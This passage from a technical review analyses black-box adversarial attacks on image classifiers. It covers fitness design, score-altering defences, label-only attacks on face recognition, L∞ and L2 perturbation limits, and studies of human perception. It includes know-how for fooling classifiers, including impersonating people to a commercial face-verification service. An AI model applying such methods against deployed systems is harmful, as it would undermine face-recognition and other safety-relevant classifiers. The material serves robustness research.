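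The margin has weaknesses too. A small margin does not necessarily mean that a small further perturbation will cause a misclassification, because scores may respond more strongly to pixel changes around one candidate than around another. The highest-scoring wrong class can also differ between candidates. If one parent raises the score for dog and the other the score for fox, a child that mixes them may not raise either score enough to cause a misclassification.

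Nesmachnow and Toutouh compared two fitness functions in their search of a generator's latent space. The first is 1 minus the highest class score, which rewards low confidence in any class. The second is the sum of 1 minus the gap between the two highest scores and 1 minus the true class's score. The two functions can rank the same pair of candidates, A and B, differently. The first ranks A higher (0.60 against 0.55), and the second ranks B higher (1.54 against 1.35).

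The second function produced more misclassified images than the first, with 35% against 24% on MNIST and 75% against 58% on CIFAR-10, but it did worse on the digits 6 and 9. The comparison suggests that it helps to reward candidates whose class scores are close. However, the second function also adds a term for the true class, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. The result also may not hold for searches with a norm limit.

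### Saturation and logarithms

Most classifiers compute their probabilities from logits z with the softmax function:

> f_k = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Dividing two scores cancels the sum, so log(f_k / f_y) = z_k − z_y. Let the lead g be the true class's logit minus the highest wrong logit. With only two classes, f_y = 1/(1 + exp(−g)), which gives these values:

| Lead g | True score f_y | −log f_y | Log of wrong score over true score |
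|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.999955 | 0.000045 | −10 |
| 9 | 0.999877 | 0.000123 | −9 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | −1 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0 |

With two classes, cutting the true class's logit lead from 10 to 9 lowers its softmax score by only 0.00008. Cutting the lead from 1 to 0 lowers the score by 0.23, about 3,000 times as much, because the score saturates, or flattens, near 1. If the model's operator rounds scores to three decimals, candidates with leads of 10 and 9 both score 1.000, and the attacker can't rank them.

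Taking the logarithm of the true class's score does not help, because the logarithm is almost a straight line near 1, so the third column is as flat at the top as the second. A logarithm helps when the attacker applies it to a small score, such as the target's score at the start of an attack. As the lead falls from 10 to 9, the wrong class's score rises from 0.000045 to 0.000123, and its logarithm rises by about 1. The logarithm of the target's score flattens only as that score nears 1, when the attack has already succeeded, while the log-odds don't flatten near 0 or near 1.

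Alzantot and colleagues also found that logarithms helped to avoid numerical instability. In 32-bit arithmetic, when the true class's logit leads by 18, its score rounds to exactly 1, but the wrong class's score of about 0.000000015 remains distinct from zero. A logarithm can only spread out differences still present in the returned scores. If the operator has rounded the small score to zero, its logarithm is undefined and the information is lost. Logits avoid this problem because they show the lead directly.

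### When the spacing matters

Some selection rules use only the order of the candidates by fitness. In tournament selection, the attacker draws a few candidates at random and keeps the best; Nesmachnow and Toutouh draw three. Other such rules keep the best N candidates or, as in the one-pixel attack, the better of a parent and its child. Under these rules, replacing the fitness F with any increasing function of F doesn't change which candidates are selected, so confidence and cross-entropy are interchangeable unless rounding creates ties.

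Other methods use the fitness values themselves. GenAttack selects parents with probabilities from a softmax of their fitness, and natural evolution strategies weight each random direction by its fitness. Chen and colleagues' POBA-GA uses roulette-wheel selection, in which a candidate's chance of becoming a parent is its fitness divided by the population's total. In their example, six candidates have fitness values between 0.45 and 0.95, and the best has a 21% chance.

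That rule needs positive values, but margins are negative until the attack succeeds. For A and B, with margins of −0.25 and −0.01, the printed formula gives A, the worse candidate, a 96% chance of being selected. Adding a large enough constant to every fitness corrects the order, but the size of the constant changes how strongly selection favours the better candidate. Adding 0.26 gives B a 96% chance, while adding 1.25 gives it only 55%.

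### Penalties for size

An attacker who wants a small perturbation can subtract a charge for size from the fitness:

> F(δ) = attack term − λ × size of δ

The weight λ determines how much the margin must increase to offset a one-unit increase in the L2 norm. Suppose candidate C has a margin of +0.60 and an L2 norm of 4.0, candidate D has a margin of +0.10 and a norm of 2.0, and the unaltered image has a margin of −0.80.

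| λ | C | D | Unaltered image | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | −0.10 | −0.80 | C |
| 0.3 | −0.60 | −0.50 | −0.80 | D |
| 0.6 | −1.80 | −1.10 | −0.80 | Unaltered image |

The top-ranked candidate changes from C to D at λ = 0.25 and to the unaltered image at λ = 0.45. Under an L2 budget of 3.0, the search selects a perturbation that exceeds the budget when λ = 0.1 and selects the unaltered image when λ = 0.6. The useful range of λ depends on the image and the candidates, so the attacker does not know it in advance. Because a penalty can't guarantee a limit, a norm-limited attack has to enforce its budget separately. Another option is to treat attack strength and perturbation size as separate objectives, which avoids choosing λ.

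Chen and colleagues reduce the risk of stalling at the original image by applying the penalty only after success:

> F = margin − α × Z(δ)/Z_max, if the model misclassifies x + δ
>
> F = margin, otherwise

Z measures perturbation size, and Z_max is the largest Z in the population when the attack first succeeds. They chose α = 3 because larger values hardly shrank the perturbation further. On the ImageNet classifier VGG19, the attack first succeeded after 536 queries on average but used 3,786 in all, so about 86% of its queries came after the first success.

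Taken literally, the formula can rank a successful candidate below an unsuccessful one. A successful candidate with a margin of 0.05 and 90% of the reference size scores 0.05 − 2.7 = −2.65, while an unsuccessful candidate with a margin of −0.05 scores −0.05. The 96% success rate on VGG19 suggests that the attack did not lose successful candidates this way, but the paper does not explain why. A safer rule ranks every success above every failure and applies the penalty only among the successes.

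Chen and colleagues also replaced the L2 norm with their own measure of size, designed to match how visible a change is. It passes each pixel's change through an S-shaped curve and adds up the results. With their settings for the attack, changes of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 contribute about 0.14, 0.45, 0.91 and 0.95. On VGG19, penalising this measure instead of the L2 norm reduced the final per-pixel L2 distortion from 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ to 4.3 × 10⁻⁶, with the same success rate and number of queries. But the curve is nearly flat for large changes, so doubling a pixel's change from 0.4 to 0.8 adds only 5% to its contribution. This makes the measure a poor substitute for an L∞ limit.

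### Noisy scores and averaging

Some defences randomise the input before the model classifies it, so the same candidate gets different scores each time. The search can then rank a worse candidate above a better one by chance. The attacker can query each candidate m times and average the fitness. This divides the typical error by √m but multiplies the number of queries by m.

Suppose the true fitness of two candidates differs by 0.02, and each measurement has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.10. Ranking them from one query each gives the wrong order 44% of the time. Averaging 32 queries per candidate reduces this to 21%, and reducing it to 5% takes about 136 queries per candidate.

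Alzantot and colleagues averaged each candidate's fitness over 32 queries when attacking total variance minimisation, a defence that randomly drops half of the pixels and reconstructs the image by solving a denoising problem. One generation of six candidates therefore took 192 queries. The fitness was the average, over a candidate's queries, of the logarithm of the target's score minus the logarithm of the highest other score.

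Averaging the logarithms of the target scores favours candidates that score consistently across draws. If one candidate scores 0.90 in one draw and 0.001 in the next, and another scores 0.30 in both, the first has the higher average score (0.45), but the second has the higher average logarithm (−1.2, compared with −3.5).

The attack reached its target on 70% of CIFAR-10 images with an L∞ limit of 0.15. It needed a median of 5,888 × 32 = 188,416 queries, compared with 804 for the undefended model at a limit of 0.05. The defence lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 80% to 40%, so the test does not show how well the attack would work against a randomised model that is still accurate.

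The attack counted as a success only if the model returned the target label three times in a row. This test is weak when an attack can repeat it often. A candidate that gets the target label on 30% of queries has a 0.3³ = 2.7% chance of passing a single test. If the search tests such a candidate with new queries in each of 100 generations, the chance of at least one pass is about 94%. A stricter evaluation would fix the final candidate, then estimate its success rate on new queries.

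### Defences that alter the scores

Other defences change the scores instead of the input. Since they can keep the top class unchanged, they don't reduce ordinary accuracy. *Random Logit Scaling*, a 2026 defence, multiplies the logits by a random factor. A positive factor preserves the order of the classes within one answer but can reverse the order of two candidates. If their leads are 2 and 3 and the factors are 1.5 and 0.8, the attacker sees leads of 3.0 and 2.4. If the defence draws a new factor for every query, the attacker can restore the order by averaging over repeated queries.

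Averaging does not help against a deterministic defence, because repeating a query returns the same altered scores. Javeri and colleagues use a deterministic wrapper to steer searches in a bad direction. It limits the total absolute change to the returned probabilities so they stay useful to ordinary users.

*Dashed Line Defense* shows how altered scores disrupt a ranking. An earlier defence, Adversarial Attack on Attackers, divides the possible leads into intervals and, in its linear version, reverses the order within each one. With intervals of length 6, it reports a true lead of 5 as 1 and a true lead of 4 as 2, so a candidate that reduces the lead appears to increase it. An attacker who discovers this can keep the candidates that look worse.

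Dashed Line Defense prevents this by dividing each interval into narrow strips that alternate between two rules. With the experiments' settings, a true lead g between 0 and 6 becomes either 1.8 + 0.7g or 1.8 − 0.3g, depending on the strip. True leads of 5.0, 4.1 and 4.0 then appear as 0.30, 4.67 and 0.60. The candidate furthest from success looks best, and reversing the order would not correct the ranking. Candidates in different intervals keep their order, but the last interval covers every lead from 6 down to 0, where the attack succeeds.

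The experiments used Square Attack, a random search with one candidate, on 1,000 ImageNet images that the model classified correctly. The L∞ budget was 0.05, and the query limit was 2,500. The table shows the remaining accuracy of WideResNet-50. The reversing attack switches between keeping lower and higher reported leads whenever it stalls. The annealing attack sometimes accepts a candidate that looks worse, but does so less often over time.

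| Defence | Standard attack | Reversing attack | Annealing attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 5.9% | 58.1% |
| Random input noise, stronger setting | 53.3% | 55.7% | 56.2% |
| Adversarial Attack on Attackers, linear | 73.4% | 22.2% | 61.9% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 72.3% | 71.9% | 60.9% |

Dashed Line Defense performs best across the tested attacks, but its 60.9% accuracy is little evidence of the classifier's robustness. The annealing attack is weak even against the undefended model, leaving it at 58.1% accuracy, while the standard attack leaves it at 1.6%. The defence never changes a predicted label, so every adversarial example for the undefended model still works against the defended one. On these images, the model's robust accuracy is therefore at most 1.6%, with or without the defence.

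These experiments did not test a population. If a population's leads spanned several intervals, the fitness function could still rank members from different intervals correctly, but its ranking within the last interval would be just as disordered.

### When only the label is visible

With label-only access, the attacker can't compute any of these formulas, and fitness is flat wherever the prediction is correct.

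When a model returns only a label, an attack can estimate class scores from noisy copies of each candidate, as in the label-only attack of Ilyas and colleagues. Chen and colleagues used 100 copies per candidate and took the share of copies assigned each label as that label's confidence. On VGG19, the success rate fell from 98% to 73%, and the average number of queries to the first success rose from 536 to 6,276. The paper's text describes this increase as about 100 times, but these figures give a factor of about 12. At 100 queries per estimate, 6,276 queries cover only about 63 candidates, little more than one generation of 50. Either many of the successes came from the starting noise, or the count leaves out some of the queries.

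Dong, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, turn the problem around. Their attack starts from an image x′ that the model already misclassifies and moves it towards the original x. In the terms used here, the fitness is:

> F = −‖x′ − x‖₂, if the model misclassifies x′ as required
>
> F = −∞, otherwise

The distance varies smoothly and the attacker can calculate it without a query, so they need the label only to check that a candidate is still legal. The attack starts from random noise if the goal is to make a system fail to recognise a person, and from the target person's photograph if the goal is to impersonate them.

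The attack keeps one parent and creates one child at a time:

1. Draw random changes on a 45 × 45 colour grid, using only a twentieth of the variables.
2. Enlarge the result to the full 112 × 112 image.
3. Add a small step towards the original image.
4. Replace the parent if the child is closer to the original and the model still misclassifies it.

The third step is essential. Let v = x′ − x be the current difference from the original. A random change z gives a new squared distance of:

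> ‖v + z‖² = ‖v‖² + 2 v·z + ‖z‖²

The image has 37,632 coordinates, so a random z is almost perpendicular to v. If ‖v‖ = 1 and ‖z‖ = 0.1, the middle term typically has a magnitude of about 0.001, while the last term adds 0.01. Nearly every random change therefore increases the distance. If the child also moves 2% of the way towards the original, the squared distance is about 0.98² + 0.01 = 0.970, so the child is closer. Dong and colleagues increase the size of the step towards the original when more than a fifth of recent children succeed, and reduce it otherwise.

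Every result is misclassified by construction, so they measured performance by distance instead of success rate. On 500 pairs of photographs of the same person, they tried to stop the face-recognition model ArcFace from matching the two. The mean squared error was 0.0028 after 1,000 queries, 0.00015 after 5,000 and 0.000016 after 100,000, which for images of this size correspond to L2 norms of about 10.3, 2.4 and 0.8. An attack that estimated scores from labels needed more than 1,000 queries for each update, and its mean squared error was still 0.039 (an L2 norm of about 38) after 5,000 queries.

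Dong and colleagues also attacked a commercial face-verification service from Tencent, using ten pairs of photographs of different people and at most 10,000 queries per pair. The service returned a similarity score, but they used only whether it exceeded 90, their threshold for a match. Their attack reached an average mean squared error of 0.0025, compared with 0.016 for the next best method. The attack that estimated scores from labels did not find an adversarial image within the query limit.

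## L∞ and L2 limits on the perturbation

An L∞ limit of ε bounds the change to each coordinate separately, so the permitted perturbations form a cube with sides of length 2ε. An L2 limit of ε bounds the combined change across all coordinates, so the permitted perturbations form a ball of radius ε. The choice of limit affects how an attacker brings a candidate back into the permitted set, how well two parents combine, and how visible the result is.

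### How the two norms compare

Let m be the L∞ norm of δ, the size of its largest change. One of the d terms in the sum of squares equals m², and no term is larger, so:

> m² ≤ Σ δᵢ² ≤ d·m²
>
> ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞

The L2 norm of a perturbation ranges from its L∞ norm, when only one coordinate changes, to √d times its L∞ norm, when all d coordinates change by the same amount.

For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072 and √d is about 55.4. Common limits are 8/255 under L∞ and 0.5 under L2. Changing every coordinate by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit. Spreading an L2 norm of 0.5 evenly allows a change of about 2.3/255 per coordinate. Within the same L2 limit, the attacker could instead change only 254 coordinates by 8/255 each, or a single coordinate by 0.5, which is half the full brightness range.

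Neither set of allowed perturbations contains the other, so robustness under one limit guarantees little under the other. A model with no adversarial example within an L2 limit of 0.5 has none within an L∞ limit of 2.3/255, because the L∞ cube of that size fits inside the L2 ball. A model with no adversarial example within an L∞ limit of 8/255 is guaranteed to resist L2 perturbations only up to a norm of 8/255, or 0.031, which is about a sixteenth of the usual L2 limit.

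The best perturbation also has a different form under each limit. If F is close to linear with gradient g, the best L∞ perturbation is a corner of the cube, as the two-valued encoding assumes, so even a coordinate with a tiny gradient changes by the full amount. The best L2 perturbation is proportional to the gradient, δ = εg/‖g‖₂, so coordinates with larger gradients change more. For example, g = (0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1) has length 1. With an L2 limit of 0.10, the best perturbation is (0.09, 0.03, 0.03, 0.01), which raises F by 0.10. With an L∞ limit of 0.05, the best perturbation is 0.05 in every coordinate. Its L2 norm is also 0.10, but it raises F by only 0.08.

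The two limits also lead to different random starting points. If the attacker draws each δᵢ uniformly between −ε and +ε, a typical coordinate starts halfway to its limit. In a uniform draw from an L2 ball in 3,072 dimensions, nearly every point lies close to the surface, because only 0.99³⁰⁷², or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, of the ball's volume is within 99% of its radius. The first generation of an L2 search drawn this way therefore starts almost at the limit, and a random mutation will usually push a candidate over it.

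Attacks that share an L∞ limit can still differ in L2 norm. Alzantot and colleagues compared GenAttack with the natural evolution strategies of Ilyas and colleagues at an L∞ limit of 0.05. GenAttack needed about 25% fewer queries, but its per-pixel L2 distance was 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ for the evolution strategies. They attributed the difference mainly to GenAttack's enlarged low-resolution noise. Comparing query counts under a limit on one norm can therefore miss a difference in the other.

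### Projecting back into the permitted set

Projection measures distance to the nearest permitted point in the L2 norm, whichever norm the limit uses. For an L∞ limit, each coordinate can be treated separately, and the nearest permitted value is the closer end of its interval:

> δᵢ → min(ε, max(−ε, δᵢ))

For an L2 limit, the attacker multiplies the whole perturbation by one factor:

> δ → δ · ε/‖δ‖₂, if ‖δ‖₂ > ε

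The rescaled point is the closest permitted point to the perturbation δ, because every point of the ball is at least ‖δ‖₂ − ε away from δ and the rescaled point is exactly that far away.

For example, the perturbation (0.03, −0.04, −0.04) has an L2 norm of about 0.064. To meet an L2 limit of 0.05, it is scaled by 0.78, which gives (0.023, −0.031, −0.031). To meet an L∞ limit of 0.03, each coordinate is clipped to between −0.03 and 0.03, which gives (0.03, −0.03, −0.03) and changes only the last two coordinates.

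The attacker must also clip each pixel to the range from 0 to 1. If the original pixel is in this range, clipping only moves the perturbed pixel back towards its original value, as with the direct encoding, so it can't raise either norm. If earlier processing has left an original pixel at 1.02, clipping alone changes it by 0.02.

Saving the result as an ordinary image file can push the perturbation over the limit, because the file stores brightness in whole steps. An L∞ limit of 0.05 is 12.75 steps, so a pixel that has risen by 12.75 steps rounds to a rise of 13, or 0.051. Rounding towards the original prevents this, as does setting the limit to a whole number of steps, such as 8/255.

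Under L∞, the attacker can apply the two clips in either order and get the same nearest point, but under L2 the order matters. Let x = (0.50, 0.98), δ = (0.06, 0.08) and ε = 0.05. Rescaling and then clipping gives (0.030, 0.020), with a norm of 0.036, so more than a quarter of the budget goes unused. Clipping and then rescaling gives (0.047, 0.016), which uses all of it. Both results are permitted, but neither is the nearest permitted point, which is (0.046, 0.020). On images with large white or black areas, an attacker who clips last can leave much of the L2 budget unused.

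### What repair does to earlier changes

Rescaling weakens every change the search has made so far. Suppose a candidate has an L2 norm of 0.5, the full budget, and the search adds a step of length 0.1 at right angles to it. The norm rises to √(0.25 + 0.01), or about 0.510, and rescaling multiplies everything by 0.981. This loss compounds, so after 35 such steps a change from the beginning of the search has about half its original strength, even if no later step changed the same coordinates.

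Clipping changes only the coordinates that exceed the limit, so a change made early in an L∞ search keeps its full strength until a later step alters the same coordinate. An L∞ search can therefore build up a perturbation piece by piece, while in an L2 search each new piece shrinks the earlier ones.

Rescaling preserves the ratios between coordinates, which clipping can change. For example, if a search produces the perturbation (0.10, 0.02), the first coordinate changes five times as much as the second. Clipping at 0.05 gives (0.05, 0.02), which reduces the ratio to 2.5. Clipping also undoes any step that pushes a coordinate further past its limit.

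### Combining two permitted parents

Many genetic algorithms create a child by taking each coordinate from one parent or the other. The child always satisfies the L∞ limit, since each of its values already met the limit in a parent. GenAttack clips every child after mutation, and only the mutation makes this necessary. In its CIFAR-10 experiments, mutation could add as much as ε to a coordinate, so one already at the limit could reach 2ε.

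Under L2 the swap can break the limit. Suppose the child c takes the coordinates in a set S from parent a and the rest from parent b. Then:

> ‖c‖₂² = Σ_{i in S} aᵢ² + Σ_{i not in S} bᵢ² ≤ ‖a‖₂² + ‖b‖₂² ≤ 2ε²

Under an L2 limit of ε, the child's norm can reach √2·ε, which is 41% over the limit. This happens when each parent has norm ε and is nonzero only in coordinates that the child takes from it. For example, with ε = 0.05, the parents (0.05, 0) and (0, 0.05) can produce the child (0.05, 0.05), which has a norm of 0.071. The complementary child, which takes each coordinate from the other parent, is (0, 0). In general, the squared norms of the two children have the same sum as those of their parents.

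When the parents change many coordinates, the child's norm rarely comes near the worst case of 41% over ε. Suppose both parents have norm ε, with changes spread over all d coordinates like independent normal noise, and the child takes each coordinate from either parent with equal chance. The child's squared norm averages ε², with a standard deviation of about ε²/√d. For 3,072 coordinates, the norm is typically within 1% of ε. About half the children exceed ε, and projection shrinks those by about 1%. The 41% excess is a realistic risk when the parents change only a few coordinates, or when they concentrate their changes in different regions of the image and the child takes whole regions from each.

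Averaging two parents respects both limits. For any weight w between 0 and 1, the triangle inequality gives:

> ‖wa + (1 − w)b‖ ≤ w‖a‖ + (1 − w)‖b‖ ≤ ε

Averaging parents keeps the child within the limit under any norm, and it also keeps pixels in range. But it moves the child towards the original image. The average of two perpendicular perturbations of L2 norm ε has norm 0.71ε, and the average of ten mutually perpendicular ones has norm 0.32ε. Under L∞, a pixel changed by +ε in one parent and −ε in the other returns to its original value.

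Roith and colleagues saw this drift in consensus-based optimisation, which pulls all candidates towards a weighted average. They averaged five candidates, each made of random squares at the full L∞ limit. When the weights were nearly equal, the squares faded and no longer reached the limit. Weighting the fittest candidate more heavily made the average a stronger attack. In a two-dimensional example, the only region that gave the target class was a small one at the edge of the permitted ball. Natural evolution strategies reached it, but the consensus method did not. Roith and colleagues suggest that the inward pull may explain this failure.

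A child that satisfies the norm limit may still have low fitness. If F is nearly linear, each coordinate contributes gᵢδᵢ independently, and two complementary children divide their parents' contributions between them, so one child can be fitter than both parents. Averaging the parents can't achieve this, because the fitness of the average is the average of their fitnesses. Under L2, however, the average of dissimilar parents has a smaller norm than the limit allows, so it can be scaled up. With g = (1, 1), the parents (0.05, 0) and (0, 0.05) each raise F by 0.05, and so does their average, (0.025, 0.025). Scaling that average to the L2 limit of 0.05 gives about (0.035, 0.035), which raises F by about 0.071.

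Real classifiers are not linear, and a pattern that works as a whole may stop working when a search takes it apart. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *MoCo-EA*, argue that random coordinate swaps tend to break up the spatial structure of successful perturbations, so that two successful parents can have a child that fools nothing. They replace the swap with a smooth curve between the parents:

> B(t) = (1 − t)²δ₁ + 2t(1 − t)δ_c + t²δ₂, for t from 0 to 1

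The control point δ_c, which bends the curve, starts as the average of the parents. Every point on the curve is initially a weighted average of permitted points, so it is also permitted. The method then moves δ_c to make the model err along the whole curve. This can push parts of the curve outside the limit, so Kim and colleagues project each point before querying the model and also project the two children they keep.

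In tests on 25 CIFAR-10 images and 25 ImageNet images, every point checked on a curve between two successful perturbations of the same image also fooled the model, under both L∞ and L2 limits. This is good evidence that successful perturbations of an image need not be isolated. It is weaker evidence for plain averaging, because the tests used the model's gradient both to find the two perturbations and to bend the curve between them, and an attacker who sees only the model's scores doesn't have that gradient.

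### Three ways to enforce the limit

An attacker can enforce the limit at three points in the search. With query-only enforcement, the search moves candidates freely and projects a copy of each one just before sending it to the model. With candidate projection, the search replaces each out-of-bounds candidate with its projection, so the next generation builds on permitted points. With a change of variables, the search works on unrestricted numbers s, and a formula converts any s into a permitted perturbation. For L∞ the usual formula is the one from the continuous tile encoding:

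> δᵢ = ε · tanh(sᵢ)

All three methods guarantee that the model receives only permitted inputs, whereas subtracting a penalty for perturbation size from the fitness does not. The three methods differ in the information each query provides to the search.

Enforcing the limit only when querying the model creates flat regions, where different candidates have the same fitness. With an L∞ limit of 0.05, the model receives 0.05 whether the search sets a coordinate to 0.07 or 0.09. A mutation between these values uses a query without changing the model's input. If the search draws its changes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of ε, about 32% of coordinates fall outside the limit. With a standard deviation of 2ε, about 62% do.

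Under L2, moving a candidate straight outwards beyond the limit does not change its fitness. With a limit of 0.05, for example, the candidates (0.06, 0.08) and (0.12, 0.16) are both projected to (0.03, 0.04) before the model is queried. Sideways steps have less effect the further out the candidate is. At a distance r from the original, a short sideways step of length s moves the queried point by about s·ε/r, where ε is the limit. Selection does not bring such a candidate back, because its fitness is no worse than that of its projection.

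The tanh formula also flattens, but only gradually. A small change in s changes δ by ε times as much at s = 0, 0.07ε times as much at s = 2, and 0.01ε times as much at s = 3. Two candidates can therefore still differ slightly in fitness, and a search that uses only their order can still rank them. The formula never quite reaches the corners of the cube, but at s = 3 it gives 99.5% of ε, which is close enough in practice.

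The formula δ = ε · tanh(‖s‖₂) · s/‖s‖₂, with δ = 0 at s = 0, enforces an L2 limit by keeping the direction of s and limiting the length of δ to ε. Applying tanh to each coordinate does not enforce this limit, because 3,072 coordinates close to ε have an L2 norm close to 55ε. Both formulas still require clipping to the pixel range.

Roith and colleagues compared query-only enforcement to tanh in targeted attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with an L∞ limit of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries. They searched with diagonal CMA, an evolution strategy that adapts a separate step size for each variable. The query figures cover only successful attacks.

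| Enforcement | Failures | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the query only | 0.5% | 983.6 | 729 |
| tanh change of variables | 0% | 840.1 | 645 |

The tanh version used about 15% fewer queries on average. Roith and colleagues had expected it to do better and attribute the shortfall to the flat regions. This explanation fits the geometry, but they did not measure how far the candidates strayed. The effect is modest, since query-only enforcement still succeeded on 99.5% of images. The comparison covers only one search method on one network.

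For their other methods, including natural evolution strategies and consensus-based optimisation, they mostly projected the candidates. They found only minor differences between projection and tanh under L∞ limits, and chose tanh for CMA because it let them run an existing software package unchanged. Even when they projected the candidates, they kept a final projection before each query as a safeguard. The evidence therefore supports keeping the search itself within the limit, but gives little reason to prefer one way of doing so.

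### Do small norms mean invisible changes?

Papers on adversarial examples often describe norm-limited perturbations as imperceptible. Alzantot and colleagues call GenAttack's results visually imperceptible at L∞ limits of 0.05 for colour photographs and 0.3 for handwritten digits, but they report no test with viewers. The claim could mean that people still give the altered image its original label or that they can't see any change, and researchers have tested both.

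In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) tested whether people still classify altered images correctly. They asked 399 people online to sort small images into ten classes. Some participants saw unaltered images, others saw images altered to fool a neural network, and the rest saw images altered to fool both the network and people. No participant saw two versions of the same image. To mislead people, the researchers started from perturbations that gave a low structural similarity index, a standard measure of how well an altered image preserves the original's brightness, contrast and local structure. They kept the index high for images meant to fool only the network. The table shows how often people chose the correct class on CIFAR-10.

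| Size of perturbation | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ norm of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Two perturbations of the same norm can therefore affect people very differently. Under the L∞ limit, even the images meant to fool only the network lowered human accuracy from 91% to 79%, a statistically significant drop. Some of an attack's "successes" at that limit may be images whose labels people would also dispute.

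These perturbations were large, though. An L2 norm of 6 is twelve times the common limit of 0.5, and an L∞ norm of 0.1 is about three times 8/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to fool people at lower limits. They also say that the adversarial examples in earlier papers may well have been imperceptible, since a limit that permits visible changes does not force an attack to make them. Their study shows that, at the sizes they tested, limiting the norm does not guarantee that people will still give an image its original label. It leaves open whether an L∞ limit of 8/255 or an L2 limit of 0.5 would.

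Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, measured how strong a perturbation must be for people to notice it. Participants looked at photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 × 299 pixels, and pressed a key to strengthen a perturbation one step at a time until they could just see it. Of 68 participants, 42 passed the attention checks. If a norm matched human sight, every perturbation of a given photograph would become visible at the same value of that norm.

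The table shows two perturbations of the cat, one confined to a small central box and the other to a large one. The L∞ values are the medians Sen and colleagues found, rescaled to the range 0 to 1, and the other norms follow from them. The 3-norm is the cube root of the sum of the cubed absolute changes.

| Changed area | Coordinates | L∞ when noticed | L2 when noticed | 3-norm when noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
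| 8 × 12 pixels | 288 | 0.137 | 2.3 | 0.91 |
| 101 × 101 pixels | 30,603 | 0.047 | 8.2 | 1.47 |

The L∞ and L2 norms depart from human perception in opposite directions. People noticed the large box at about a third of the L∞ norm that the small box needed, because L∞ does not measure how much of the picture changes. But they noticed the small box at less than a third of the L2 norm that the large box needed, because L2 gives too much weight to area. The 3-norm lies between the two and comes closer to giving a single threshold for both boxes. Across all their data, Sen and colleagues found that the 3-norm fitted better than the other measures they tried, including earth mover's distance, structural similarity and distances between a network's internal features, although the 3-norm at which people noticed a change still varied widely.

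No choice of p makes the norm match human perception completely. Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values in the cat photograph, either scattered at random or placed around the eyes. If the number of values and the size of the change are the same, every p-norm is the same too. Yet people noticed the change at a median of 62 brightness steps when the values were scattered and 37 when they were around the eyes. People look at eyes, but a p-norm weights all pixels equally. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) makes the same objection and adds that changes at edges also count for more.

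Some of the thresholds fall within the limits that attackers use. Half the participants noticed the large box on the panda at 6 brightness steps or fewer, which is within an L∞ limit of 8/255. On the macaw, the median threshold for noticing noise from a gradient-based attack was an L2 norm equivalent to about 2.0 steps per coordinate. The L2 limit of 3.0 that Roith and colleagues used on ImageNet images allows almost exactly that much. Participants didn't notice a perturbation that moved every value of the macaw towards mid-grey until about 8.5 steps.

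These participants had an easy task, however, because they knew a change was coming, watched it grow, and could go back to the original at any time. Someone who sees only the finished image would probably need a larger change to notice it. The study also used three photographs, much larger than CIFAR-10 images. Its evidence that L∞ and L2 misrank perturbations by visibility is therefore stronger than its evidence about how large a perturbation must be to become visible.

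An attacker needs larger perturbations to fool a more robust model. According to *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019), visible artefacts appear when an attack has to work reliably against robust networks.

### Measures closer to human sight

One alternative is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which passes both images through a neural network and measures how far apart the network's internal activations are. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), people judged images from seven kinds of attack, each at three strengths. LPIPS based on AlexNet had a correlation of 0.94 with how visible the changes were. Even with an untrained network, LPIPS tracked visibility better than the L2 norm did.

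This seems to contradict Sen and colleagues, who found that network features fitted their data worse than ordinary norms. But they used only the last hidden layer of Inception-v3, while LPIPS combines several layers, including early ones that respond to local detail. They also looked for a single threshold that applied to every image, and a measure can rank attacks correctly by visibility without having one.

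An LPIPS limit is difficult to enforce in a population search because no simple formula gives the nearest image within the limit. The attacker has to approximate the projection or discard candidates that exceed the limit. Checking a candidate needs no queries to the attacked model, because the attacker can run AlexNet separately. But small perturbations can fool AlexNet too, so a search under an LPIPS limit may find changes that have a small LPIPS distance but that people see easily.

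In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), an evolution strategy proposes candidates and people pick those that look most like the original. The search converged within a few rounds, different people made similar choices, and their picks could differ from a ranking by the sum of absolute changes. Human judgments measure similarity directly, but people probably couldn't judge every candidate in an attack of 10,000 queries.

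### The limit as a test condition

Norm limits can also exclude changes that people hardly notice. Sharif and colleagues give examples of slightly rotated or shifted CIFAR-10 images that look much the same as the originals. Their L2 distance from the originals is at least 15.8 and their L∞ distance is at least 0.87, both more than 25 times the common limits. A small norm is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

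The usual reply is that a norm limit is useful even if it doesn't model human sight, because it defines the same set of inputs for every attack and research group. Anyone can check whether an image is in that set without recruiting participants. Without a shared limit, an attack could raise its success rate by making larger changes, and no one could compare two attacks or two defences. This helps explain why Roith and colleagues and Kim and colleagues still used norm limits in 2026, eight years after the study by Sharif and colleagues.

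The reply works only if researchers state the norm, the pixel scale, the image size and any rounding. Image size matters especially for L2, because doubling an image's width and height by copying each pixel into a block of four doubles the L2 norm of the same visible change, while the L∞ norm stays the same. An L2 limit of 3.0 is therefore stricter on a large image than on a small one.

Reproducibility also doesn't determine how large ε should be. A misclassification within the limit counts against the model only if the original label still applies, which is a judgement about how people would label the perturbed input. A small ε makes that judgement safer but leaves more harmless-looking changes untested, and passing the test is little evidence that the model handles those. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes that models hardened against L∞ perturbations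 still fail on small rotations and shifts.

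## A genetic algorithm step by step
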